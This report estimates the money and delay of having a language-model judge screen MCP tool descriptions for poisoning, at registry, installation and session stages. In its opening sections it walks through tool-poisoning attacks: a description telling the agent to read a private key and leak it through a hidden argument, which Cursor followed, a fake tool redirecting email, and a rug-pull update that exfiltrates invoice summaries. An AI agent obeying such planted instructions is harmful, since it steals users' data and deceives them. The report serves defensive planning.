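# What it costs, in money and delay, to have language models review agent tool descriptions

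## What gets reviewed, when, and what has to be paid for

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as one that queries a database or sends an email. Other people write many of those tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in late 2024, is an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by outside programs, known as servers. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

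Before an agent can use a tool, its model has to read the tool metadata that the server sends. This consists of the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. The model reads the metadata alongside the user's request and cannot reliably treat the request as instructions and the metadata as reference material. Anyone who writes a tool description is therefore writing part of the agent's instructions, which an attacker can exploit. One defence is to have a second language model, the judge, read the metadata first and decide whether it is safe or malicious. This review costs money and may add a delay.

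### A harmless tool and a poisoned one

Here is a complete definition of a harmless (and invented) tool, in the form that MCP servers use:

```json
{
  "name": "next_high_tide",
  "description": "Give the time of the next high tide at a harbour",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "harbour": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Harbour and country, e.g. Dover, UK"
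      }
    },
    "required": ["harbour"]
  }
}
```

Servers may add extras such as a display title or icons, as the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out.

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a piece of text such as a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a token count in its documentation page *Token counting* for a tool similar to the tide tool that looks up the weather in a city. A request containing the weather tool and a one-line question about San Francisco comes to 403 tokens. According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page, 286 of those are a hidden prompt that the company adds to any request to that model that includes tools, which leaves 117 for the definition and the question. The question takes up perhaps a dozen, so the definition comes to about 100. The tide tool has the same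 structure and is almost exactly as long, so its definition should also come to about 100 tokens.

A cruder method gives a lower count. Anthropic equates 10 kilobytes of web page with about 2,500 tokens, or four characters a token. At that rate the definition's 240 or so characters, not counting spacing, would make only 60 tokens. But the definition contains many brackets and quotation marks, which probably take more tokens per character than prose does. Counts also vary by model. The tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 produces roughly 30 per cent more tokens than its predecessors from the same text. A hundred tokens is a reasonable working estimate for a small tool with one argument. Bigger tools take several times that, and one of Anthropic's own definitions, for a tool that operates a computer, took about 735.

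An agent that connects to several servers receives the metadata of all their tools, which together make up the tool list. The agent's operator already pays for this list, because Anthropic bills tool names, descriptions and schemas as input on each request that includes them. If a judge costs the same per token as the agent's own model, having it read the list once costs about as much as including the list in one more of the agent's requests, plus the cost of the judge's instructions and answer.

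The security company Invariant Labs named this attack "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025). It means hiding instructions to the agent's model inside tool metadata. In the company's example, the description of a tool called `add` began with the tool's stated purpose, adding two numbers. Then came about 75 words of instructions for the model to open a configuration file and the user's private login key, pass the contents along in a spare argument called `sidenote`, and keep the user occupied with an explanation of the mathematics. Cursor, a popular coding agent, followed these instructions. It asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window hid the stolen key.

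In a second experiment, Invariant Labs left the trusted tools unchanged and wrote in the description of a fake addition tool that all email had to go to a different address. The agent then misdirected messages through a legitimate `send_email` tool from another server. An attacker can do harm with a tool that is never called, so a reviewer can't save money by reading only the descriptions of tools an agent is likely to use.

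### Publication, installation, session

A server's author typically publishes it in a registry, a public catalogue from which users install. Review is cheapest here because one reading covers everyone who installs that version later. The registry's operator pays, and only the author might have to wait. The wait hardly matters, since a model judge needs only seconds and the official catalogue's maintainers expect marketplaces to collect new entries about once an hour (Model Context Protocol, *The MCP Registry*). An operator in no hurry can also use batch processing, for which Anthropic charges half price.

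The official registry does not do this work, however. Its maintainers check that publishers own the names they publish under, and leave security scanning to the sites that host the code and to downstream marketplaces. The Model Context Protocol maintainers warn users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". When the registry opened in preview in September 2025, the plan was for Model Context Protocol community members to report bad servers and for maintainers to remove them. Socket, a software security company, quoted one of those maintainers, Tadas Antanavicius, as deferring countermeasures against tool poisoning until after the first basic version. A marketplace that wants to review tool descriptions can't get them from the registry. A registry entry gives a server's name, its location, instructions for running it and a general description, but the tool metadata comes from the server itself.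 Someone has to start or contact each server and request its tool list before a language model can review it.

The user waits only once for a review at installation, and a few seconds are easy to bear when adding new software. The user, an employer or the company that makes the agent pays for the review. The total bill can be far larger than at the registry, since the same text may be reviewed again for every installer. In return, the review covers the metadata this particular user will receive. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to vary its tool list according to the caller's permissions, so a registry's scanner without an account might see fewer tools than a paying customer. The specification forbids varying the list from one connection to the next, but a dishonest server could do it anyway and show scanners a clean version.

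Tool descriptions can also change after approval, which Invariant Labs called a rug pull. Microsoft (2026) describes one in a finance department that has approved an outside server to validate suppliers' bank details. A developer pushes an update that keeps the tool's name and user-facing summary but adds instructions to the description for the agent to gather the last thirty unpaid invoices and send a summary of them with its next call. If the change doesn't require a new approval, it takes effect at once. When an analyst then asks a routine question, the agent sends out the invoice summary and returns a normal-looking answer. Microsoft advises reviewing changes to tool metadata as rigorously as changes to the agent's own system prompt.

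Catching this requires a check when a session starts and another whenever a server changes its tools. (A session here means a stretch of work with one set of connected servers. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) reports that the protocol's designers removed its own formal sessions in July 2026.) The natural place for the check is a gateway, a program between the agent and the servers that can inspect, change or block what passes. The gateway's operator, usually an employer, pays for the checks, but the user has to wait for them, and does so repeatedly, unlike the person installing a server.

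A gateway can avoid repeat reviews by storing each verdict under a content hash, a short fingerprint of the exact text reviewed, and calling the judge only when the fingerprint is new. The protocol offers some help in deciding when to fetch a tool list again. Servers must now state how long each list counts as fresh and whether a shared gateway may reuse it for other users. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) gives five minutes as an example of a freshness time. A server can also send a notice that its tools have changed, which cancels the stored copy immediately. But the freshness time is only a hint, and it comes from the server, which may be the attacker. Servers built with the official Python kit declare a freshness time of zero by default, as Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* explains, so many agents will fetch the list often. An unchanged list doesn't need another review,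 and comparing fingerprints takes almost no time and doesn't depend on the server's honesty.

### The price of one review, and the wait

For a single call to the judge, the cost is

cost = (instruction tokens + metadata tokens) × input price + output tokens × output price

The instructions are the standing text describing what the judge should look for, and the output is the verdict. Providers price input and output separately, and in Anthropic's current price list an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

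If the instructions take 500 tokens and the tool description 100, a five-token verdict such as "safe" or "malicious" makes the review cost as much as 625 input tokens, since each output token costs five times as much as an input token. A 160-token verdict with a short explanation raises that to 1,400. On the cheapest model in Anthropic's list, a dollar would buy about 16,000 of the short reviews or 7,000 of the long ones. Some models also produce hidden reasoning tokens before they answer, and OpenAI bills for these, so even a one-word verdict may be billed as many more tokens than the user sees.

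In that example, the instructions are five times as long as the tool description. A reviewer can send the instructions once for ten small tools by putting them all in one call, which takes 1,500 input tokens instead of the 6,000 needed for ten separate calls. But the judge is itself a language model, so one poisoned description might sway its verdict on the other nine.

The delay has its own sum:

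delay = network time + reading time + writing time

Network time is the time spent sending the request to the provider and getting the response back, and there is none if the judge runs on the same machine. Reading is quick for its length because a model can process many input tokens together. Writing is slow because the model produces one token at a time, each depending on the ones before, and every token needs another pass through the whole model. At an assumed 80 tokens a second, the five-token verdict takes about 0.06 seconds to write and the 160-token verdict takes two seconds. A verdict with reasoning therefore costs more and takes longer, and the wait grows much faster than the price. In return, it gives a person an explanation to check when the judge flags a tool that looks fine.

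Rules avoid nearly all of this. A rule compares characters against a pattern, while a model with eight billion parameters performs about sixteen billion arithmetic operations per token. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, timed both on one laptop, using a test set of tool descriptions and other kinds of text. A set of 93 patterns took a median of 0.63 milliseconds per item. Items that went to a judge, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model limited to 160 tokens of output, took a median of 2.2 seconds, about 3,500 times as long. The exact ratio is specific to that laptop. A hosted judge on faster hardware would generate text more quickly but add network time, and it would still be far slower than a pattern match.

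### Two designs, and how to count their mistakes

The simplest design sends everything to the judge. The alternative is a cascade, a sequence of checks in which each stage passes only some items to the next, more expensive one. In its simplest form, a filter made of rules or a small classifier reads every tool, and the judge reads only what the filter flags as suspicious.

Cisco's *MCP Scanner*, a free tool for checking servers, has the parts for both designs. Users can run its pattern rules, language-model judge and Cisco-hosted inspection service separately or together. A user who runs only the rules pays for no tokens. Running only the judge gives the first design, while running the rules first and sending only the flagged tools to the judge would make a cascade. The scanner can also be used at more than one point in the review process, since it can read a saved tool list, the configurations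 already on a user's machine or a live server.

Cheap checks are worth having only if they catch enough, and the laptop test supplies real counts for the usual measures. This is how the 93 patterns, working alone, sorted 5,000 items:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 2,124 | 1,355 | 3,479 |
| Harmless | 92 | 1,429 | 1,521 |
| Total | 2,216 | 2,784 | 5,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious items that a check catches, here 2,124 of 3,479, or 61 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, 92 of 1,521, or 6 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, 2,124 of 2,216, or 96 per cent.

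That precision figure is inflated because seven in ten items in the test set were malicious. If the other two rates stayed the same in a catalogue of 10,000 tools, of which one in a hundred was poisoned, the rules would catch 61 of the 100 poisoned tools and flag about 600 harmless ones, so precision would fall to 9 per cent. Anyone planning for a real registry should therefore distrust a precision figure from a test set made up mostly of attacks.

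The cost of a cascade depends largely on its escalation rate, the share of all items that the first stages send to the judge. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also ran a full cascade on the same items, with a different rule module and an additional filter before the judge, and it escalated 1,628 of the 5,000, or 33 per cent. A filter's false positives raise the rate, because each harmless tool it flags requires another call to the judge. When a filter misses a poisoned tool, it adds no review cost, but the cascade can't catch the tool because the judge never sees it.

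## Estimating the cost of reviewing a whole registry

In the simplest design, the judge reads every tool, with no filter beforehand. One pass over about 65,000 servers would cost roughly $1,700 at mid-range prices, and under $100 with the cheapest model on Anthropic's price list. The estimate depends on the number of servers, which is the least certain input, as well as the number of tools per server, the length of each tool and the model's price.

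### How many servers there are

The official MCP registry grows so fast that a count goes out of date within weeks. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports 3,510 active servers on 30 April 2026 and 18,966 on 28 July. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports 24,135 on 22 August. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 49,562 records by 24 October, in a snapshot with only the latest version of each entry.

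The number would have been far higher without that restriction, because the registry returns a separate record for every version a developer has published. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded 72,606 records in August and found that they covered 21,643 servers, so counting records instead of servers would more than triple the estimate. One server in *mcp registry census*, a public dataset of registry snapshots, has 1,175 versions.

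Other collections include servers outside the official registry. According to Afsar, 64,611 servers were collected for MCPZoo, a set for studying security at run time. Li and Gao's *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reached 67,057 by adding up the listings of several public directories in June and July 2025. A server listed in two directories can be counted twice in such a sum, but using a single directory would miss servers listed only elsewhere. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) analyzed an early collection of about 10,000 servers, of which 862 appeared on all three of the directories MCP.so, Pulse and Glama, while 3,494 appeared on MCP.so alone. Directories also differ greatly in size. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compared marketplaces and reported 45,340 listings on Baidu's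 MCP World and 17,858 on MCP.so.

Many listed servers cannot be started or reached. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from the official registry's npm packages, which run on the user's own machine, and tried to start each one once. Only 195 worked. Another 150 failed to start properly, 53 required credentials and two packages had disappeared. Wang and colleagues contacted 1,000 of the registry's remote servers, which run on their operators' machines, and could not reach 40 of them in October and 119 of them a month later.

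Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, reported that servers disappeared much faster, with 41.6 per cent of one group of live servers gone three days later. But Padilla also searched certificate logs and hosting platforms, which probably turn up many short-lived experiments. The figures from Wang and colleagues are the better guide for a registry.

The largest count comes from a study of advertising, *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), which tried 332,130 remote addresses in November 2026. Of these, 101,363 answered and listed what they offered, while 159,724 required credentials. A dead address adds nothing to the cost of running the judge, since there is no text to read. A server behind a login is a bigger problem, because it may have many users and a reviewer without an account can't see its tools.

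MCPZoo's 64,611 servers are a reasonable middle case. Only 37,288 of them ran, even with a system of agents to repair the broken ones, but the total number of servers reachable in late 2026 is probably higher than 64,611.

### Tools per server and tokens per tool

Two academic collections each average about nine tools per server. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, found 90,200 tools on 10,121 servers, and Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, analysed 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers.

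Newer counts are higher. In *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (2026), Tim Schipper, the developer who runs an index called MCP Observatory, reports 496,883 tools for the 33,222 servers whose tools the index had captured. PolicyLayer, which sells software that limits which tools an agent sees, covers 5,402 servers in *Your MCP servers spend tokens before the agent starts*, with an average of 21 tools each.

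| Source | Date | Tools | Servers | Tools per server |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2025 | 12,230 | 1,360 | 9.0 |
| Zha and colleagues | April–July 2025 | 90,200 | 10,121 | 8.9 |
| PolicyLayer | July 2026 | 115,367 | 5,402 | 21.4 |
| Afsar | August 2026 | 2,766 | 195 | 14.2 |
| Schipper | September 2026 | 496,883 | 33,222 | 15.0 |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | November 2026 | 1,179,788 | 98,542 | 12.0 |

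Some of the rise may come from differences in method, since Zha and colleagues extracted tools from source code while Afsar and Pouryousef and colleagues queried running servers. But servers also seem to gain tools as they age. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the version histories of 515 servers and found that the average number of tools, the number of arguments and the length of descriptions all tended to rise. Nine tools per server is therefore probably low for late 2026, and 12 to 15 looks more realistic.

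Half the working servers in Afsar's sample had eight tools or fewer, while one had 300. The mean number of tools per server is still the right figure for estimating the total cost, because the total includes the servers with the most tools.

The clearest measurement of tokens per tool for a single product comes from Sentry, which makes error-monitoring software. Sentry's *Token Cost Tracking* lists 19 tools on the company's MCP server, with 9,069 tokens of metadata in total, an average of 477 per tool. The longest definition, for a tool that searches documentation, takes 1,036 tokens. Sentry's developers recount the tokens whenever someone proposes a code change, and their guidelines treat anything over 1,000 tokens as a sign of excessive wordiness.

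PolicyLayer reports how much tool metadata servers have across a large sample, which data from a single product can't show. The median server has 2,142 tokens of it. One server in ten has at least 11,749, one in a hundred has at least 28,481, and the largest has 161,750. PolicyLayer doesn't give a mean, but it must lie between about 2,200 tokens per server, if each server has the fewest tokens its percentile allows, and about 9,950, if each has the most. At 21.4 tools per server, that is between 103 and 466 tokens per tool.

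Sentry's 477 is just above that range, so its tools are longer than average. PolicyLayer has a commercial reason to make tool lists seem to use many tokens, so its low figure per tool is easier to believe. Both companies counted with OpenAI tokenizers, so a Claude model's counts would differ.

Multiplying nine tools per server by 477 tokens per tool gives 4,293 tokens per server, which is well within PolicyLayer's limits. The two figures make a better estimate together than either does alone, because one is too low and the other too high.

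### One pass, worked through

The judge reads one tool per call, with 500 tokens of instructions, and writes a 100-token answer:

```text
64,611 servers × 9 tools      = 581,499 tools
581,499 × 477 tokens          = 277 million tokens of metadata
581,499 × 500 tokens          = 291 million tokens of instructions
581,499 × 100 tokens          =  58 million tokens of answers
```

At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the input costs $1,136 and the output $582. The total is $1,718, or about 0.3 cents per tool and 2.7 cents per server. The tool metadata accounts for less than a third of the total. The operator spends the rest on sending the same instructions 581,499 times and on the judge's answers.

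The two prices are round numbers for a mid-range model. The cheapest model in Anthropic's current list costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. For a large model, the table uses assumed prices of $10 and $50. In all three pairs, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, so the totals are proportional to the price.

| Tokens per tool | Small model, $0.10 and $0.50 | Mid-range, $2 and $10 | Large model, $10 and $50 |
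|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | $64 | $1,279 | $6,396 |
| 477 | $86 | $1,718 | $8,589 |
| 1,000 | $116 | $2,326 | $11,630 |

Making every tool description ten times as long raises the cost by only 82 per cent, because the instructions and the answer stay the same length. The choice of model changes the cost a hundredfold, so it matters far more than description length to an operator who wants to save money.

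The number of servers has a moderate effect on the total cost. Reviewing only the 37,288 running servers in MCPZoo would cost $991 at mid-range prices. Reviewing all 1,179,788 tools that Pouryousef and colleagues found on open remote servers would cost about $3,500, if those tools are as long as Sentry's. Using the small model would reduce that to $174, which a volunteer could pay.

### Ways to cut the bill, and one way to multiply it

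The table below keeps the mid-range prices and changes one or two things at a time.

| Arrangement | Cost of one pass |
|---|---:|
| One tool per call, 100-token answer | $1,718 |
| The same, with a five-token answer | $1,165 |
| The same, with repeated instructions at a tenth of the price | $1,194 |
| Nine tools per call, an answer for each tool | $1,201 |
| Nine tools per call, one answer for the whole server | $684 |
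| One tool per call, in half-price batches | $859 |
| One answer per server, in half-price batches | $342 |
| One tool per call, plus 1,000 hidden reasoning tokens each | $7,533 |

Grouping a server's tools into one call means sending the instructions once for nine tools. Many providers also offer a discount, called prompt caching, when successive requests open with the same text. At an assumed 90 per cent discount, caching saves about as much as grouping. Both nearly eliminate the cost of repeating the instructions, so using both saves little more than using one. Providers have tended to require a shared opening of at least a thousand tokens, so a 500-token instruction might not qualify for caching.

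Asking for a single answer per server saves more, but the answer is less useful. If a server with 40 tools is judged "malicious", a person still has to find the malicious tool. Grouping also risks letting one poisoned tool sway the verdicts on the others, and it fails for the biggest servers. The largest tool list in PolicyLayer's data would fill 81 per cent of a 200,000-token context window, the most text some models can take in at once.

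Grouping tools by server makes the estimate less sensitive to the number of tools per server. If the average server has 21.4 tools of 200 tokens each, which fits PolicyLayer's data, instead of nine tools of 477 tokens, the total amount of metadata hardly changes. But with one tool per call, the bill almost doubles to about $3,300, because the judge needs instructions and writes an answer more than twice as often. With one call and one answer per server, the bill stays at about $680.

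Half-price batch processing is the easiest way to save money when reviewing a registry, since hardly anyone is waiting for the results. A judge that generates 1,000 hidden reasoning tokens for each tool costs more than four times as much as one that answers directly.

### Paying only for text that has changed

A registry has to keep its reviews current. Repeating the basic pass every day would cost about $627,000 a year at mid-range prices, nearly all of it for reading text that the judge has already read. Stored verdicts avoid this. For each tool, the registry's software goes through these steps:

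1. It fetches the tool's metadata and writes it in a fixed form, with the fields always in the same order.
2. It computes a content hash of that text. With a standard method such as SHA-256, two different texts will in practice never have the same hash.
3. It looks for a stored verdict with the same hash, from the same judge and the same version of the instructions.
4. If it finds one, it reuses the verdict and pays for no tokens.
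5. If it finds none, it calls the judge and stores the verdict with the hash, the date and the text itself.

The fixed form in the first step is easy to get wrong. Bharti audited a working store of verdicts from a language model that screens the official registry's short descriptions of servers. The software that wrote the store removed stray spaces before hashing, but Bharti's first check did not, so 34 verdicts wrongly appeared out of date.

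It also matters that the software looks up verdicts by the description's text, not the server's name. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 370 had moved their remote address to a different host but kept their registry name. A verdict filed under the name would still apply to whatever the new host serves.

A registry that judges tools separately can hash them separately, so an edit to one tool requires only one new review. If the judge reads a server's whole list in one call, the hash has to cover the whole list, and any edit means reviewing all of it again. Identical text from different servers could also share a verdict, but only ten of the 2,766 tools in Afsar's sample repeated another tool's name and description exactly. Recognising the same server in several directories saves more.

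Bharti's data allow a comparison between reviewing only changed descriptions and reviewing all of them, though only for the registry's server descriptions, which are limited to 100 characters and contain no tool metadata. Over the last thirty days of the study, an average of 38.7 of the catalogue's 18,966 descriptions changed each day. Reviewing only those takes about 1/490 of the work of reviewing everything daily. Reviewing the full catalogue once a week would take about 2,700 reviews a day, and once a month about 630.

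Nobody has measured how often tool metadata changes across a registry, but two figures give a rough range. If tool lists changed as seldom as the registry's descriptions, about 132 of the 64,611 servers would need a new review each day, at a total cost of $3.50. The high figure comes from Schipper, which counted an average of 3,657 releases a day among 74,101 servers. If every release came from a different server and rewrote all its tools, the daily cost for 64,611 servers would be about $85. Schipper also counted 418 new code repositories a day, and reviewing one server from each would add $11 to the daily cost. The yearly total would then be between about $5,000 and $35,000, compared with $627,000 for reviewing every server daily.

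The true figure is probably towards the lower end. Liu and colleagues found that 32.5 per cent of the tools in a server's first version had changed by its latest, and another 22.1 per cent had disappeared. But those servers averaged 18 versions each, so a typical release would affect only a small share of the tools.

To save more, Bharti tested re-examining only the 5 per cent of servers with the most past changes. This caught only about 20 per cent of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Very few servers had ever changed their descriptions, so past changes could not be used to rank most of them, and about half the changes came from servers too new to have a history. Hashing every tool uses no tokens and removes the need to predict which servers will change.

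### When a stored verdict has to go

In the store that Bharti audited, 747 of 18,543 verdicts, or 4 per cent, were for text the registry no longer published. In 368 cases, the publisher had changed the text after the review. The other 379 verdicts were out of date from the start because the judge had read an old copy of the registry. The operator now compares hashes whenever someone looks up a verdict, and the software will not judge a copy more than 24 hours old. If the text behind a failing verdict has changed, the verdict shows as stale but still counts as a failure until the judge has read the new version.

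A verdict may need revisiting even if the hash hasn't changed, because the judge may have missed something. When the operator switches to a better model or rewrites the instructions to cover a newly discovered attack, the registry needs a full pass, since the old verdicts reflect only what the old judge could detect. A full pass is affordable at $1,718, and running one every month would cost only about $20,600 a year. The operator can run it on the stored texts without contacting any servers. If the new attack relies on a particular phrase, searching the stored texts for that phrase will find the urgent cases first.

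Expiry dates alone are a poor substitute for comparing hashes, since only 13 of the 747 outdated verdicts had passed their expiry dates. But they guarantee that the judge eventually reviews text again even if it never changes.

A stored verdict doesn't cover what a tool does when an agent calls it. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent repeated test requests to 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks, with the software versions fixed. Seven of the tools started responding differently. These changes weren't necessarily malicious, but a dishonest operator could change a tool's behaviour in the same way without changing its description, and the hash would still match.

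### What the estimate leaves out

The $1,718 covers only reading tool lists already collected from the servers. Collecting the list from a remote server can take a single request, but collecting it from a local one means installing and starting someone else's program in an isolated environment, which often fails. In *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of how servers handle access to files, only 7,222 of 21,097 catalogued servers reached the stage where the researchers tried to run them. Of those, 86 per cent of the Python servers started, but only 24 per cent of the Go servers and 12 per cent of the Rust servers did.

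The machine time is cheap. If each server took a minute to start and query, 64,611 servers would need about 1,080 hours, or $54 at an assumed five cents an hour. But stored verdicts don't reduce this cost, because the software must fetch the current text before it can compute a hash. A registry that checks daily might spend as much on fetching tool lists as on judging the changes. It would also need engineers to keep the process working as servers break.

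The estimate also excludes reviewing the tools' source code. A program that steals files can have a harmless description, and checking the code for this takes much longer than reviewing the description. The analysis in *VIPER-MCP* (2026), which looks for exploitable flaws in the code, took an average of 15 minutes per server.

The largest cost missing from this estimate is probably human work. Someone has to review the tools the judge flags, and in a catalogue where nearly everything is harmless, most flags will be mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless tool in a hundred, and a person paid $50 an hour needs five minutes to clear each one. One pass over 581,499 tools then produces about 5,800 false alarms and 480 hours of work, for roughly $24,000. That is 14 times the mid-range judge's bill and about 280 times the small one's. The false-positive rate would have to fall below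 one in a thousand for human review to cost less than the mid-range model. A more expensive judge that makes fewer such mistakes could easily save more in human review than it adds to the model bill.

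## Estimating the cost and delay of checking every session's tool list

A gateway that sends the whole tool list to the judge at the start of every session repeats the cost of reviewing the same text, whereas a registry reviews each tool once for everyone who installs it. Someone also has to wait each time while the judge processes the list. Both the cost and the wait grow with the length of the list.

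### How long the lists are

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives an example of five servers whose 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens. GitHub's 35 tools account for 26,000 of these and Slack's 11 for 21,000, while Sentry, Grafana and Splunk together take up 8,000. Connecting Jira would add 17,000. Anthropic's engineers have seen tool definitions reach 134,000 tokens inside the company. Saha, Wang and Manoharan (2026), in *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway*, report that a PayPal gateway to about 2,000 internal tools put 140,200 tokens into each conversation before the user typed anything.

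A single large server can take up 10,000 to 17,000 tokens, according to Atlassian's *Announcing mcp-compressor*. Atlassian's server for Jira and Confluence is at the lower end of that range. Many servers are much smaller. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) collects sizes from public audits. By its figures, a file server, a Git server and a web-search server together have about 5,700 tokens of metadata, a tenth of Anthropic's example.

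Published token counts for GitHub's server differ by a factor of fifteen. *The Hidden Token Tax* gives the lowest, 3,546. PolicyLayer's count is in its title, *The GitHub MCP server costs 14,406 tokens before the first call*. MCP.Directory's *MCP context bloat* quotes a user who found about 18,000 tokens in 27 tools, and Unblocked's *Where Your MCP Token Budget Actually Goes* repeats a count of 42,000. The programmer Simon Willison relayed an estimate of 55,000 in August 2025.

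| Source | Tools | Tokens | Tokens per tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *The Hidden Token Tax* | 26 | 3,546 | 136 |
| PolicyLayer | 86 | 14,406 | 168 |
| Atlassian | 94 | 17,600 | 187 |
| MCP.Directory | 27 | 18,000 | 667 |
| Anthropic | 35 | 26,000 | 743 |
| Unblocked | – | 42,000 | – |
| Willison | 93 | 55,000 | 591 |

The lowest figure is for a different program, an early reference server now in the protocol's archive. Morrow (2026), in *Scaling GitHub for your Agents*, recalls that GitHub's current server peaked at more than 100 tools before his team cut the default set to about 40. GitHub (2026) reports that merging related tools saved around 23,000 tokens, or 50 per cent, which implies about 46,000 before the change. Users can also choose which tools to load. GitHub (2025) estimates that loading three to ten tools takes 60 to 90 per cent less space than loading the default groups.

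Atlassian's and Willison's token counts differ threefold for almost the same number of tools. Version and selection don't explain the difference, but the counting method probably explains much of it. Spinov, in *Measure Your MCP Server's Token Tax in 60 Seconds*, counted one list of 14 tools in several ways with a single tokenizer. The names, descriptions and input schemas alone came to about 1,640 tokens. Including every field the server sent raised the count to 2,638, and adding line breaks and indentation raised it to 4,036. A different tokenizer can add about another 30 per cent.

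An operator should therefore budget from a token count of its own tool list rather than somebody else's. MCP.Directory describes a free way to get an exact count for Claude models. The operator sends Anthropic's token counter the same short request with and without the tool list, then subtracts one count from the other.

### The bill, by session and by definition

At $2 per million input tokens, the mid-range price in the registry estimate, having the judge read Anthropic's 55,000 tokens of metadata costs $0.11. A service with a million sessions a day would pay $110,000 a day, or about $40 million a year, for that reading alone. If each of the 58 tools gets its own call, with 500 tokens of instructions and a 100-token answer, the cost per session roughly doubles, to about $0.23. The small model, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, would do the same work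 for just over a cent per session, which is still $11,300 a day.

Whether $0.11 is a lot depends on how the agent handles the list. Suppose an agent loads all 55,000 tokens, makes 20 requests in a session and gets a 90 per cent discount on repeated text after the first request. Its operator pays the equivalent of 2.9 full readings, so one more by the judge adds about a third to the cost of reading the list. But many agents no longer load everything. PayPal's gateway now gives the agent a search tool instead of the full list, which cut the tool metadata in its context from 140,200 tokens to 1,300. A judge that still read the full list at the start of every session would read about a hundred times as much tool metadata as the agent.

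When sessions share stored verdicts through a gateway, the cost depends on the number of distinct tool definitions instead of the number of sessions. If a million sessions use the same 58 tools, the judge reviews each tool once, for $0.23 in total. Reviewing PayPal's 2,000 tools once would cost about $4.30 at mid-range prices, nearly all of it for instructions and answers. Rereading the same list for 10,000 sessions a day would cost $2,800 daily. Even if a public service's users together connected every tool in the registry estimate, the service would pay $1,718 for the first pass and then roughly $15 to $96 a day for new and changed tools.

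Under the protocol, a server labels each tool list either "public", which lets a gateway serve a stored copy to any user, or "private", which limits the copy to the same login. Servers built with the official Python kit default to "private", according to Model Context Protocol. These labels apply to copies of the list, but a verdict can be just a fingerprint and the word "safe", so a gateway can share verdicts on private lists too, provided that it keeps the text itself separate for each user.

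### How long agents take to start anyway

Even without a judge, an agent that waits for all its servers can be slow to start. Vaughan (2026), in *The MCP Cold-Start Problem*, describes a case from the bug tracker of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which six servers with over 156 tools took between 1.78 and 5.03 seconds each. He wrote in July that the servers started at the same time, which would mean a wait of about five seconds. But a month later, in *Codex CLI v0.151.0* (2026), he wrote that they started one after another, which would take between 11 and 30 seconds. Swift (2025), in *Fixing slow Zed agent startup times*, timed a single setup at about 5 seconds in a terminal and 30 in the Zed editor, which was downloading a browser-control server at every launch.

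Messages between agent and server account for very little of the delay. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) reports a measured time of 0.01 milliseconds for a typical exchange with a server on the same machine. For a remote server in the same region, it estimates 30 milliseconds, or 62 with a gateway in between. Routing traffic through a gateway therefore adds little delay, and the user would notice only the wait for the judge's calls.

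A gateway can hide part of that delay by sending each server's tools to the judge as soon as they arrive. The judge reviews the fast servers' tools while the slow servers are still starting. If the judge keeps up, the only delay it adds for the user is the time it takes to review the tools that arrive last.

### Waiting for 58 verdicts

Suppose the judge has to review n tools, and that reviewing them separately would take t1, t2 and so on up to tn seconds. The delay depends on how the gateway arranges the calls:

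```text
one after another:  delay = t1 + t2 + ... + tn
all in parallel:    delay = the largest of t1, t2, ..., tn
one long prompt:    delay = network time
                            + time to read the whole list
                            + time to write all the verdicts
```

The next table applies this to Anthropic's 58 tools. It assumes 0.2 seconds of network time per call, a judge that reads 10,000 tokens a second and writes 80, and 500 tokens of instructions in every call.

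| Arrangement | Five-token verdicts | 100-token verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|
| One after another | 24 s | 93 s |
| All in parallel, if every call takes equally long | 0.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One long prompt, a verdict for each tool | 9 s | 78 s |
| One long prompt, one verdict for the whole list | 6 s | 7 s |

Few people would accept the first arrangement. The long prompt avoids 57 network trips and 57 copies of the instructions, but the judge still takes over a minute to explain every verdict. The operator can ask it to name only the tools that look suspicious, which keeps the answer short when the list is clean, but reading the list still takes more than five seconds.

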